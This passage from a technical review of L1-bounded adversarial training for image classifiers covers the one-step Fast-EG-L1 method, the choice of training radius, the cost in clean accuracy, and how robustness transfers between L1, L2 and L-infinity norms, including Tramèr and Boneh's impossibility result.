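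This argument leaves out the curvature of the loss, so it can explain why a step becomes inaccurate but not why the collapse is sudden. If it is right, the participation ratio, which measures how many values the gradient is spread over, should rise as L1 training with sparse steps begins to collapse. In Mehouachi and Jabari's L-infinity runs, the ratio dropped at that point. Repeating Croce and Hein's ten-step SLIDE run while recording the participation ratio would test this prediction.

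## How can L1 training be made both cheap and stable?

Training with ten steps of L1-APGD produces a robust network, but the attack takes up most of the training time. A single step would save most of that time if the training did not collapse. Jiang and colleagues designed Fast-EG-L1 to train with one step without collapsing. "EG" stands for Euclidean geometry, because the method measures its step in the L2 norm and uses the L1 norm only to limit the resulting perturbation.

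### One step of Fast-EG-L1

For each batch of training images, with a test radius of ε, the trainer does the following.

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
2. Scale g to an L2 length of √ε and add it to the change δ made so far.
3. Project the result onto the L1 ball of radius 2ε, which is twice the test radius.
4. Update the weights on the altered images.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

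$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{2\varepsilon}\left(\delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right),$$

where Π is the projection. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 12, the step has an L2 length of √12, or about 3.46, and the projection limits the total change to 24. As noted earlier, √12 is also the greatest L2 length that the test allows, so the step is long enough to reach the farthest permitted change. If the gradient had twelve equal entries and zeros elsewhere, the step would move each of those twelve values by exactly 1.

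The toy gradient (4, 3, −2, 1) shows how this differs from coordinate ascent. With ε = 1.2, the scaled gradient is (0.8, 0.6, −0.4, 0.2), a total change of 2.0. Fast-EG-L1 would not change this, because its limit would be 2.4. To show the effect of the projection, the table uses a limit of 1.2 instead and ignores the box constraint.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Total change | Gain g·δ |
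|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate ascent on one value | +1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Gradient step of length √1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| The same step after projection | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

The projection reduces the size of every change by 0.2, which removes the smallest one. The result still changes three of the four values, so it is denser than the result of coordinate ascent. It is also the weaker attack on a linear loss, because it has a smaller gain for the same budget.

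A CIFAR-10 image has far more values, and the projection removes most of the changes. If the gradient's entries again follow a bell curve centred on zero, the step moves a typical value by about 1/16, and all the changes add up to about 153. To bring the total down to 24, the projection shrinks every change by about 0.07 and sets smaller changes to zero, which leaves about 770 values changed.

| Step on a CIFAR-10 image | Values changed |
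|---|---|
| Boxed step at radius 12 | about 25 |
| SLIDE at 1% | 31 |
| SLIDE at 5% | 154 |
| Fast-EG-L1 step projected to radius 12 | about 430 |
| Fast-EG-L1 step projected to radius 24 | about 770 |

The number of changed values also depends on the gradient. If the gradient were spread equally over just 40 values, the step would change only those 40, and the projection would have nothing to remove. Fast-EG-L1 therefore makes denser changes than coordinate ascent and varies the number of changed values from image to image. Because it addresses both suspected causes of collapse, sparsity and uniformity, we can't tell from its success which explanation is right.

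### Why train at twice the test radius?

Jiang and colleagues tried five training radii on CIFAR-10, always testing at radius 12.

| Training radius | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 38.2 | 48.9 | 50.3 | 49.6 | 48.1 |

The training radius hardly matters above 18, but training at the test radius lowers the result by about 12 points. A larger radius probably helps because it lets the step change more values, roughly 770 instead of 430, and makes the step stronger. Under the bell-curve assumption, a Fast-EG-L1 step projected to radius 12 has about a quarter less gain than the boxed step. At radius 24, it has about a third more gain than the boxed step at radius 12, so the extra budget more than makes up for spreading the change.

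The training radius affects how Fast-EG-L1 compares with other methods. At a training radius of 12, it is only about two points above one-step training with a random start and well below several other low-compute methods. Jiang and colleagues' poster summarising their results does not give the training radii of the other methods. If those methods were trained at the test radius, some of Fast-EG-L1's lead may come from its larger training radius, and a fair comparison would give every method the same choice of radii.

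*Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against $l_1$ Bounded Adversarial Attacks* describes Fast-EG-L1 as having no extra hyper-parameters to tune. That is reasonable in practice, because Jiang and colleagues set the step to √ε and the radius to 2ε on all three of their datasets.

### Accuracy and training time

The table compares Fast-EG-L1 with L1-APGD training and six methods that need less compute than L1-APGD. It lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack and training time in hours. ImageNet-100 contains photographs from 100 of ImageNet's classes. ATTA starts each attack from the change it found in an earlier epoch, NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on altered and unaltered images, and AdaAT adapts the step size.

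| Training method | CIFAR-10, radius 12 | Hours | CIFAR-100, radius 6 | ImageNet-100, radius 72 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD (multi-step) | 55.8 | 2.58 | 42.2 | – | – |
| Fast-EG-L1 | 50.3 | 0.67 | 38.0 | 46.7 | 22.1 |
| NuAT | 48.4 | 1.01 | 36.5 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| ATTA | 46.6 | 0.67 | 33.7 | – | – |
| N-FGSM | 44.2 | 0.65 | 35.8 | 30.3 | 23.5 |
| GradAlign | 36.4 | 1.52 | 33.2 | – | – |
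| Random start | 36.3 | 0.76 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 22.1 |
| AdaAT | 31.8 | 0.88 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 27.0 |

Training times on CIFAR-100 were almost the same as on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, Fast-EG-L1 trains in about a quarter of the time L1-APGD takes and keeps about 90% of its robust accuracy, losing 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100. The gap on ImageNet-100 is unknown because there is no multi-step result for that dataset. If the ratio of training times were the same as on CIFAR-10, L1-APGD would need about 85 hours on ImageNet-100.

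The poster does not list the number of steps L1-APGD took, but the training times allow a rough estimate. If an attack step takes two units of computation and a weight update takes three, a one-step method uses five units per batch. L1-APGD's 2.58 hours then correspond to about eight steps. Data loading and the extra work inside L1-APGD would shift this estimate, so it is compatible with the usual ten steps.

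The gap on CIFAR-10 is about nine points when compared with the 59.5% that Croce and Hein report for ten-step L1-APGD training in their work on fine-tuning. But the training schedules and test procedures differ, so 5.5 points is a better estimate of the accuracy lost by using a single step.

Fast-EG-L1's lead over NuAT is small, at 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on ImageNet-100, and the poster doesn't report how much results vary between runs. Its speed advantage is clearer, since NuAT takes about 50% longer on CIFAR-10 and 32% longer on ImageNet-100. A one-step method related to NuAT may do better still. Sriramanan and colleagues combined an output penalty with a gradually increasing radius, and this method came closer to its multi-step counterpart than Fast-EG-L1 did to its own. But Jiang and colleagues' table doesn't include it, and nobody seems to have compared it with Fast-EG-L1 under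 the same conditions.

One-step training has come much closer to matching multi-step training for L-infinity than for L1. In the L-infinity benchmark described earlier, Mehouachi and Jabari report that NuAT scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10, within half a point of multi-step PGD. In the L1 comparison, the one-step method trails the multi-step one by more than seven points. Part of the difference may be that researchers have put less effort into L1, since they have proposed dozens of fast methods for L-infinity and only a handful for L1.

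Jiang and colleagues' 2023 figures appear to be the latest comparison of L1 training methods that need little compute. The one later report of Fast-EG-L1 in use is by Zhong and colleagues, who trained a CIFAR-10 network with it at a training radius of 24, to compare with their work on attacks that change a fixed number of pixels, and saw no collapse. Chen Liu is an author of both studies, so this is not an independent replication.

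### Why do L-infinity remedies help unevenly?

GradAlign barely improves on the random start under L1. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.1 points higher, and it takes twice as long to train. In the L-infinity benchmark, its robust accuracy was almost five points higher.

A likely reason is that GradAlign controls the angle between nearby gradients, and their largest entries can differ even when that angle is small. In the earlier example, the first two entries of the toy gradient went from (4, 3.9) to (3.9, 4), and the whole L1 budget moved to another value. The cosine between those two gradients is 0.9997, so GradAlign would hardly penalise the difference.

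In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, Zhong, Huang and Liu attribute collapse under L2 and L-infinity to attacks that make changes of the wrong size. When the attack may change only a fixed number of pixels, they attribute collapse to changes in the wrong places. An L1 attack has to get both right, because it must divide its budget among pixels as well as set the size of the step. Remedies that adjust only the step size would therefore solve half of the problem. AdaAT's results are consistent with this, since it does worse than the random start on all three datasets, but a badly tuned step size could also explain them.

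N-FGSM's results are harder to explain. It scores 7.9 points higher than the random start on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 higher on CIFAR-100, but 6.4 lower on ImageNet-100. Its strong starting noise probably makes the training changes denser, which should help. But an L1 budget limits the total change across all the values in an image, and a standard ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Noise spread evenly over such a photograph at radius 72 would be about an eighth as strong per value as noise at radius 12 on CIFAR-10, which may be too weak to have much effect.

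NuAT is the only competing method that beats the random start on all three datasets. Its penalty applies to the network's outputs, so it does not depend on the attack choosing the best pixel values. NuAT also did best of the eight existing remedies that Zhong and colleagues tried against attacks on a fixed number of pixels, reaching 51.9% while GradAlign and ATTA both scored zero. Still, Sriramanan and colleagues' run at a fixed radius showed that an output penalty alone is not always enough.

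We would expect a full collapse to produce a score close to zero, and none of the scores in Jiang and colleagues' table is that low. The weaker methods may have trained stably but performed poorly, or their scores may come from checkpoints saved before a collapse. It is therefore difficult to tell whether a remedy failed to stabilise training or just produced a weaker network.

A theorem from Zhong and colleagues suggests why L1 training may be less stable to begin with. It bounds how abruptly the gradient used to update the weights can change after a small update, and the bound grows with the distance between the worst permitted change to an image before the update and the worst one after it. Measured in the L2 norm, two permitted changes at the usual CIFAR-10 radii can be at most 1.0 apart for L2 attacks, about 3.5 for L-infinity and 4.9 for L1. Training also tends to collapse more readily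 in that order, with L2 the most stable and L1 the least.

These are only upper limits, and whether the training changes jump that far depends on the attack. Coordinate ascent can easily produce jumps, whereas in Fast-EG-L1 the scaled gradient and its projection both vary continuously unless the gradient is close to zero. This continuity may contribute to Fast-EG-L1's stability as much as the density of its changes does.

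Even so, the L1 loss appears to remain the roughest of the three. Zhong and colleagues plotted how the adversarial loss changes when a trained network's weights move slightly in two directions. For L1 it ranged from roughly 1.4 to 2.2, compared with about 0.65 to 0.80 for L2 and 0.98 to 1.08 for L-infinity. The L1 network had a training radius of 24, twice the usual one, which probably explains some of the difference.

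### Starting from a robust network

A trainer can also save time by fine-tuning a network that already resists another kind of attack. Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks and trained it against L1 attacks for three more epochs. Its robust accuracy at radius 12 rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, almost ten points above the previous best of 60.3%. This comparison overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because the network was much larger than the previous best one and had used 500,000 additional images.

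Three epochs can also take a long time. With the additional images, each epoch of adversarial training on this network took over 10,000 seconds, so the fine-tuning took more than eight hours. For a ResNet-18, three epochs took only about eight minutes. Croce and Hein's scheme for the ResNet-18 used L1 and L-infinity attacks on different batches. It raised the network's L1 robust accuracy from 7.7% to 48.7%, close to Fast-EG-L1's 50.3%, while keeping most of its L-infinity robustness.

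Fine-tuning requires a network that has already been trained to withstand L-infinity attacks. At 151 seconds per epoch for 80 epochs, this training would take about 3.4 hours for the ResNet-18, longer than Jiang and colleagues' whole L1-APGD run, though the hardware may differ. Starting from an ordinary network would avoid this step, but Croce and Hein found that it gave clearly lower clean accuracy and robustness. Fine-tuning therefore saves time mainly for people who can download a suitable robust network.

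The savings matter most on ImageNet, where L1 attacks are especially slow. Croce and Hein used fifteen attack steps for L1 and five for L-infinity, because the search inside the L1 ball and the box needs more iterations. An epoch took 20 hours for L1 and 6 hours for L-infinity. One epoch of L1 fine-tuning raised the robust accuracy of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 2.7% to 33.9% at radius 255. By the same rough count of computation, using one step instead of fifteen would cut the L1 epoch from 20 hours to about three, if the training stayed stable.

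### Training on fewer images

These methods save time by shortening the attack or reducing the number of epochs. Another approach is to attack fewer images in each epoch. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) selects a small set of training images, called a coreset, and weights them so that their combined gradient approximates that of the full dataset.

Suppose three images would change two of the network's weights by (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), for a total of (2, 1). The trainer can get the same update from the first and third images by counting the first one twice, so it needs to compute only two attacks instead of three. Real gradients rarely match exactly, and the best subset changes as the network learns, so the trainer has to repeat the selection and accept some error.

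Earlier selection methods worked only for ordinary training. The adversarial version chooses images by their gradients under attack and can work with PGD under different norms. It made adversarial training two to three times faster and slightly reduced clean and robust accuracy. If L1-APGD training sped up as much, it would take between 0.9 and 1.3 hours on CIFAR-10 instead of 2.58. It would still be slower than Fast-EG-L1, but it could be the better choice if it lost less than 5.5 points of robust accuracy. Because selection leaves the attack unchanged, it would probably not prevent the collapse that Croce and Hein saw with SLIDE.

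## What does L1 robustness cost in accuracy on unaltered images?

Training for L1 robustness takes longer and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for every image within the radius, so the network can't rely on details that a permitted change could erase, even where those details help it classify unaltered photographs.

The PreAct ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein trained with ten steps of L1-APGD classifies 87.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In their later work on fine-tuning, they report 94.4% for the same architecture with ordinary training. L1 training therefore lowered accuracy by about 7.3 points and more than doubled the error rate on unaltered images, from 5.6% to 12.9%, but it raised robust accuracy at radius 12 from 0.0% to 60.3%. The L1-trained network makes fewer mistakes overall once more than about 11%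 of the images it receives are under attack at that radius.

Croce and Hein measured the 87.1% on 1,000 test images, so its standard error is about 1.1 points. The table shows how the network's accuracy falls as the attacker's radius grows.

| L1 radius | Accuracy | Share of the initially correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 87.1 | 100 |
| 8 | 70.6 | 81 |
| 12 | 60.3 | 69 |
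| 16 | 50.6 | 58 |

The figures for radii 8 and 12 come from L1-AutoAttack, and the one for 16 comes from a single run of L1-APGD. At radius 12, a single L1-APGD run gave 61.3%, one point higher than L1-AutoAttack, so the 50.6% at radius 16 is probably slightly too high. Accuracy under attack falls by about 2.5 points per unit of radius between 8 and 16, with no sudden drop past the training radius of 12.

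### Why L1-APGD training scored 60.3% in one paper and 55.8% in another

Jiang and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with L1-APGD and tested it at radius 12, but its robust accuracy was 55.77%. The difference must come from the rest of the set-up, because the training method and the radius match.

Croce and Hein trained for 100 epochs with a peak learning rate of 0.1 and used softplus, a smooth replacement for the usual activation function. For their fine-tuning work, they repeated the training three times with a different learning-rate schedule and 80 epochs, keeping the most robust checkpoint. These runs averaged 85.9% clean and 59.5% robust accuracy, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.8 points. The 60.3% robust accuracy was therefore not a chance result of one run, and L1 training in this set-up lowers clean accuracy by between seven and ten points.

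Jiang and colleagues' run was probably much shorter. Croce and Hein needed 195 seconds per epoch on a V100 graphics card. At that speed, the 2.58 hours Jiang and colleagues report would cover about 48 epochs, and 100 epochs would take 5.4 hours. This inference is weaker if Jiang and colleagues used a faster card. Sampling error may also contribute, since a score of 60.3% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

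The 59.5% figure is better for comparing L1 with the other norms, because Croce and Hein trained L2 and L-infinity networks in the same way.

### When a smaller training radius loses on both counts

Normally the training radius controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. At a radius of zero, adversarial training is ordinary training, with high clean accuracy and no robustness. Raising the radius should lower clean accuracy and, up to a point, raise robust accuracy.

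Jiang and colleagues varied the training radius of Fast-EG-L1, their one-step method, while keeping the test radius ε at 12.

| Training radius | 12 (ε) | 18 (1.5ε) | 24 (2ε) | 30 (2.5ε) | 36 (3ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69.70 | 78.35 | 76.14 | 72.77 | 70.05 |
| Robust accuracy | 38.15 | 48.85 | 50.27 | 49.63 | 48.10 |

The network trained at 18 has 8.65 points higher clean accuracy and 10.70 points higher robust accuracy than the one trained at 12. The network trained at 12 is worse on both measures than the other four, including the one trained at 36, so its result is a training failure rather than one end of a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

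This failure looks different from the usual collapse because clean accuracy is low and a good deal of robustness remains. When Pan's L-infinity runs collapsed, clean accuracy rose and robustness disappeared. As with the weaker methods that Jiang and colleagues tested, the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the run collapsed after a saved checkpoint or just trained poorly.

Clean accuracy trades off against robust accuracy only between training radii of 18 and 24. Going from 18 to 24 lowers clean accuracy by 2.21 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.42. Beyond 24, both fall, so a larger training radius makes sense only for someone who expects attacks larger than 12. If all mistakes count equally, training at 18 gives higher overall accuracy than training at 24 unless more than about 61% of images are under attack. Jiang and colleagues recommend 24, which is reasonable if robustness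 is the goal, although differences this small might not appear in a second set of runs.

At the recommended radius, Fast-EG-L1's clean accuracy is 11 points lower than that of Croce and Hein's L1-APGD network. Some of this gap must come from the different set-ups. Jiang and colleagues' comparison with L1-APGD covers only robust accuracy and training time, so it doesn't show how much single-step training lowers clean accuracy.

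### L1 beside L2 and L-infinity

If L1 robustness inherently required a greater loss of accuracy, an L1-trained network should do worse on its own norm than L2- and L-infinity-trained networks do on theirs. Croce and Hein trained a PreAct ResNet-18 and a larger network, the WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 for each of the three norms, using the same data and ten steps of APGD each time. The table gives averages over repeated runs, with each network tested only on the norm it was trained for.

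| Norm and radius | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | 88.9 | 68.7 | 88.2 | 70.9 |
| L1, 12 | 85.9 | 59.5 | 83.7 | 61.6 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 84.0 | 48.1 | 82.6 | 52.0 |

L1 comes between L2 and L-infinity on every measure. Ordinary training gives about 94.4% clean accuracy with either architecture, so training for robustness lowers the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 5.5 points for L2, 8.5 for L1 and 10.4 for L-infinity. The difference in clean accuracy between L1 and L-infinity is small enough to be partly noise, unlike the 11-point difference in robust accuracy.

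The larger network unexpectedly has lower clean accuracy than the smaller one, but the two were trained differently. Croce and Hein trained the larger one for only 30 epochs and with TRADES, a loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on altered and unaltered images. The comparison between norms is still fair within each architecture.

Training for L1 robustness takes slightly more computation here. With the ResNet-18, an epoch took 195 seconds for L1 and about 152 for the other norms. With the WideResNet, it took 949 seconds for L1 and about 925 for the others. The extra time probably goes into sorting pixel values for the L1 projection, which takes equally long whatever the size of the network and is therefore a smaller share of the training time for a large one.

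### Why the radii prevent a verdict

The ranking of L1 as harder than L2 and easier than L-infinity depends on the choice of radius 12, which has no special geometric significance. A modest change of radius would put L1 level with either norm. The L1-trained network scored 70.6% at radius 8 and 50.6% at radius 16. Interpolating between its scores suggests it would match the L2 network's 68.7% at an L1 radius of about 8.7, and extending the trend suggests it would match the L-infinity network's 48.1% at about 17.

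One could try to choose an L1 radius that makes the attacker as powerful, in some sense, as an L-infinity attacker with a radius of 8/255. That radius depends on which measure of power one decides to equalise.

| What the two radii should have in common | L1 radius |
|---|---|
| The shift in a linear model's score, if it relies on a single value | 0.03 |
| The volume of the permitted set, ignoring the box constraint | 35.5 |
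| The shift in a linear model's score, if all its weights have equal size, ignoring the box constraint | 96 |

The second row follows from the volume formulas. In d dimensions, an L1 ball has volume (2ε)ᵈ/d! and an L-infinity ball has volume (2ε)ᵈ, so equal volumes require

$$\varepsilon_1 = (d!)^{1/d}\,\varepsilon_\infty \approx \frac{d}{e}\,\varepsilon_\infty ,$$

where e is about 2.718. At an L1 radius of 0.03, L1 would be by far the easier norm to defend against. At 35.5, a network trained at radius 12 would probably resist very few attacks. I don't think any of the three is clearly right. Volume sounds the most neutral, but nearly all of an L1 ball's volume consists of changes spread thinly over most of the image, which are not the ones that gradient-based L1 attacks tend to find.

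The ranking also varies by dataset. The table gives each network's robust accuracy against attacks in the norm it was trained for, with the radius in brackets. Croce and Hein trained or fine-tuned all the networks except the L2 one for ImageNet, which they took from a public library.

| Dataset | L2 | L1 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.7 (2) | 77.2 (10) | 90.0 (0.3) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 68.7 (0.5) | 59.5 (12) | 48.1 (8/255) |
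| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.5 (2) | 28.7 (255) | 31.5 (4/255) |

The norm with the lowest clean accuracy varies by dataset. On MNIST, robust training barely reduces clean accuracy, which is 98.8% or 98.9% for all three networks. On ImageNet, L1 training reduces it the most by both measures. Fine-tuning the same L2-trained network for one epoch gave a clean accuracy of 56.8% for L1 and 59.1% for L-infinity. For the XCiT-S transformer, which already resisted L-infinity attacks, one epoch of L1 fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy from 72.8% to 65.8%, while one epoch of L2 fine-tuning lowered it only to 71.5%. Longer training might recover some of the loss.

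Even the ImageNet result depends on the choice of radius. Croce and Hein used an L1 radius of 255, for which their convex-hull formula gives an L2 radius of almost exactly 2. Their earlier paper, *Mind the Box*, used an L1 radius of 60 for the same dataset. An L2-trained ResNet-50 from the same public library has an L1 robust accuracy of 40.5% at radius 60 and 14.0% at radius 255. Someone who kept the earlier radius could easily have found L1 to be the mildest of the three.

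### Has L1 had the same scale and data?

As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 network with the highest L-infinity robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It is a very large WideResNet trained with 300 million synthetic images, and it comes from the 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. None of the ranked networks is newer than 2024.

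That clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below the 94.78% of the leaderboard's ordinary WideResNet-28-10, although the robust network has the advantage of being larger and trained on far more data. Still, the loss of clean accuracy from L-infinity robustness is clearly not fixed. Small networks benefit from more data too. One PreAct ResNet-18 on the leaderboard, trained with 100 million synthetic images, has 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy, compared with the 84.0% and 48.1% that Croce and Hein obtained without extra data. The training recipes differ in other ways, so the extra data may not account for all of the improvement.

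More data should help further. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes CIFAR-10 robustness as growing with network and dataset size, then levelling off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fool people. It adds that low-quality synthetic images limit the gains.

The most closely matched comparison between L2 and L1 is older. Croce and Hein tested two WideResNet-70-16 networks from 2020, both trained with extra images, one against L2 attacks and the other against L-infinity attacks. They fine-tuned the L-infinity network to reach 70.2% accuracy under L1 attacks.

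| Norm | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy on that norm |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 94.1 | 81.7 |
| L1, after fine-tuning | 92.4 | 70.2 |
| L-infinity | 90.7 | 65.6 |

The order is the same as for the small networks, although the L1 network had only three epochs of L1 training. Its clean accuracy is about two points lower than an ordinary small network's, so the loss of accuracy from L1 training also seems to shrink with larger networks and more data. Fine-tuning the L2 network against L1 attacks instead gave almost the same result, with 92.8% clean accuracy and 68.9% robust accuracy.

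The L2 figure predates the very large synthetic datasets. The L-infinity record has since risen by about eight points, so the best L2 network today probably scores above 81.7%.

L1 training has had fewer resources than L-infinity training. The L-infinity record used 600 times as many extra images as the 500,000 available in Croce and Hein's experiment. Half of each batch came from that extra set, and an epoch ended when the 50,000 standard training images ran out, so three epochs of L1 training used at most 150,000 extra images. RobustBench began with leaderboards for L2 and L-infinity, the most studied norms, which gave researchers less reason to compete on L1. In 2021, Croce and Hein knew of no earlier work focused on training networks to resist L1 attacks alone.

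L-infinity looks harder than L1 when the networks are matched, even though the L-infinity record of 73.7% is now higher than the best L1 result at radius 12, which appears to be 70.2%. If large synthetic datasets helped L1 as much as they have helped L-infinity, the L1 record would be around 78%, but nobody appears to have run that training.

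## Does robustness to L2 or L-infinity attacks carry over to L1?

Networks trained against L-infinity attacks usually have little robustness to L1 attacks, while networks trained against L2 attacks have considerably more. Croce and Hein measured the L1 robustness of both kinds of network with L1-AutoAttack. The two networks in each row below share an architecture: ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and PreAct ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100.

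| Dataset and L1 radius | L2-trained, clean | L2-trained, under L1 attack | L-infinity-trained, clean | L-infinity-trained, under L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 91.5 | 44.2 | 88.7 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 12 | 91.5 | 26.9 | 88.7 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 12 | 58.7 | 12.1 | 54.5 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, 60 | 56.6 | 40.5 | 61.9 | 4.4 |

The likely reason is that the training attacks differ in how far they can move a single pixel value. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, an L2 attacker can move one value by half its range, but an L-infinity attacker can move it by only 3%. L-infinity training therefore never includes the large, concentrated changes that L1 attackers make.

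On CIFAR-10, covering every permitted L1 change would take about 7 times the usual L2 radius, compared with 32 times the usual L-infinity radius. The gap is wider on ImageNet. An L1 change of size 60 has an L2 length of at most √60, or about 7.7, which is only 2.6 times the radius of 3 used to train the L2 network. The usual L-infinity radius of 4/255 would have to grow 64-fold. The smaller L2 increase needed on ImageNet fits the results. Under L1 attack, the L2 network still classifies 72% of its initially correct images correctly on ImageNet, compared with 29% on CIFAR-10.

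These ratios describe the worst permitted change, and actual attacks may fall far short of it. Croce and Hein also tested their three single-norm CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s, described earlier, against attacks in the other norms. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack.

| Trained against | L1, radius 12 | L2, radius 0.5 | L-infinity, radius 8/255 | Union |
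|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 59.5 | 64.9 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| L2 | 25.3 | 68.7 | 27.3 | 20.9 |
| L-infinity | 6.3 | 59.7 | 48.1 | 6.3 |

The L-infinity network does well against L2 attacks, even though an L2 attacker can change a single value by 16 times the L-infinity limit. L2 attacks rarely concentrate their change on one value, because the gradient they follow is usually spread over many values. L1 training gives nearly as much L2 robustness as L2 training does, but L2 training gives less than half as much L1 robustness as L1 training does.

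Testing only one norm can therefore be misleading. *Auto-ART* reports that, for ten RobustBench networks, accuracy under the worst of several norms was on average 23.5 points lower than accuracy under L-infinity alone, while accuracy averaged over the norms was only 12.3 points lower. The L-infinity-trained networks were weakest against L1 attacks, and the true gap is probably larger because the framework's only L1 attack is EAD.

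Transformers are a partial exception. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks. Under L1 attacks, a ResNet-18 was 8.1% accurate, while ViT-B, a vision transformer, was 32.6% accurate, slightly more than its 31.0% under L-infinity attacks. ViT-B was less accurate than the ResNet on unaltered images (64.7% compared with 78.6%), but L1 attacks left it correct on about half of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with about a tenth for the ResNet.

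The cause of the transformers' advantage is unclear. They may spread their sensitivity over more pixel values, and comparing the participation ratios of the models' gradients could test this. The advantage was much smaller in Croce and Hein's ImageNet tests at L1 radius 255, where two L-infinity-trained transformers had robust accuracies of about 3% and a ResNet-50 had 0.0%.

### A data set on which no classifier resists both

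Robustness might transfer poorly only because each network learned what its training required. But Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for one simple kind of data, no single classifier can resist both L1 and L-infinity attacks.

Each example in their toy data belongs to class +1 or −1, with equal probability, and has d + 1 features. Writing y for the class,

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

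The feature x₀ is strong because it usually equals the class. Each of the other features is weak, since it follows a normal distribution whose mean is only slightly above or below zero, depending on the class. Their sum still predicts the class well because the noise partly cancels.

The L-infinity attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, just enough to shift the weak features' bell curves onto those of the other class. For large d, this change is far too small to reverse x₀. The L1 attacker has a total budget of 2, just enough to flip x₀ between 1 and −1. Spreading that budget over the weak features would hardly affect their sum.

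Suppose d is 10,000, α is 3 and p₀ is 0.95. Then η is 0.03 and the L-infinity radius is 0.06. For class +1, the sum of the weak features averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100. The L-infinity attacker can lower this sum by 600, and the L1 attacker by only 2.

| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Uses only the sign of the weak features' sum | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

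The proof uses inputs whose features disagree to show that combining the two kinds of feature does not help. Call an input type A if x₀ indicates class +1 and the weak features indicate class −1, and type B if the reverse holds.

1. The L-infinity attacker reverses the weak features. This turns examples of class +1 into type A and examples of class −1 into type B.
2. The L1 attacker reverses x₀. This turns examples of class +1 into type B and examples of class −1 into type A.
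3. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on type A, and b the probability that it does so on type B. Its accuracy is then ½(1 + a − b) under the L-infinity attack and ½(1 + b − a) under the L1 attack.
4. The two accuracies add up to exactly 1, whatever a and b are.

Type A inputs from the two attackers have the same distribution but opposite correct answers, so any accuracy gained against one attacker is lost against the other. The average accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%, which a classifier could reach by always answering +1. Stronger attacks within the same limits could only lower this average.

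The result depends on how the data and the radii were chosen. Each useful feature is vulnerable to one of the attackers, and the proof does not show that photographs are like this. With an L1 radius below 1, the classifier that uses only x₀ would resist both attackers. People can usually recognise a photograph after either kind of change at standard radii, so images must contain some information that survives both. Tramèr and Boneh stress that their distribution is much simpler than real data.

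The theorem doesn't make L1 the harder norm either, since it treats the two attackers symmetrically.

### How large is the conflict on real images?

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against L1 attacks of radius 7.8 and another against L-infinity attacks of radius 4/255. The networks reached robust accuracies of 66.2% and 71.0%, respectively. If the two goals didn't conflict, a single network could in principle resist both attacks on 66.2% of the images. The best jointly trained network reached 61.1%, about five points lower, so the conflict was much weaker than in the toy data, where it was complete.

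That network resisted the attacks on all its training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that such networks memorise more because they fail to find features that withstand both attacks. More training data might therefore reduce the conflict, though they did not test this.

On MNIST the shortfall was much larger. Networks trained separately for each norm reached at least 71.8% against attacks in that norm, but the best jointly trained network had a union accuracy of 52.4%. Part of this gap came from gradient masking, which also affected the L-infinity-trained MNIST network described earlier.

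*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network and tested whether training on one of 21 attacks reduced robustness to the others. The total effect was negative, but some individual effects were positive. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved resistance to most "semantic" attacks, while training on most semantic attacks weakened resistance to norm-bounded ones.

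### Training against several norms at once

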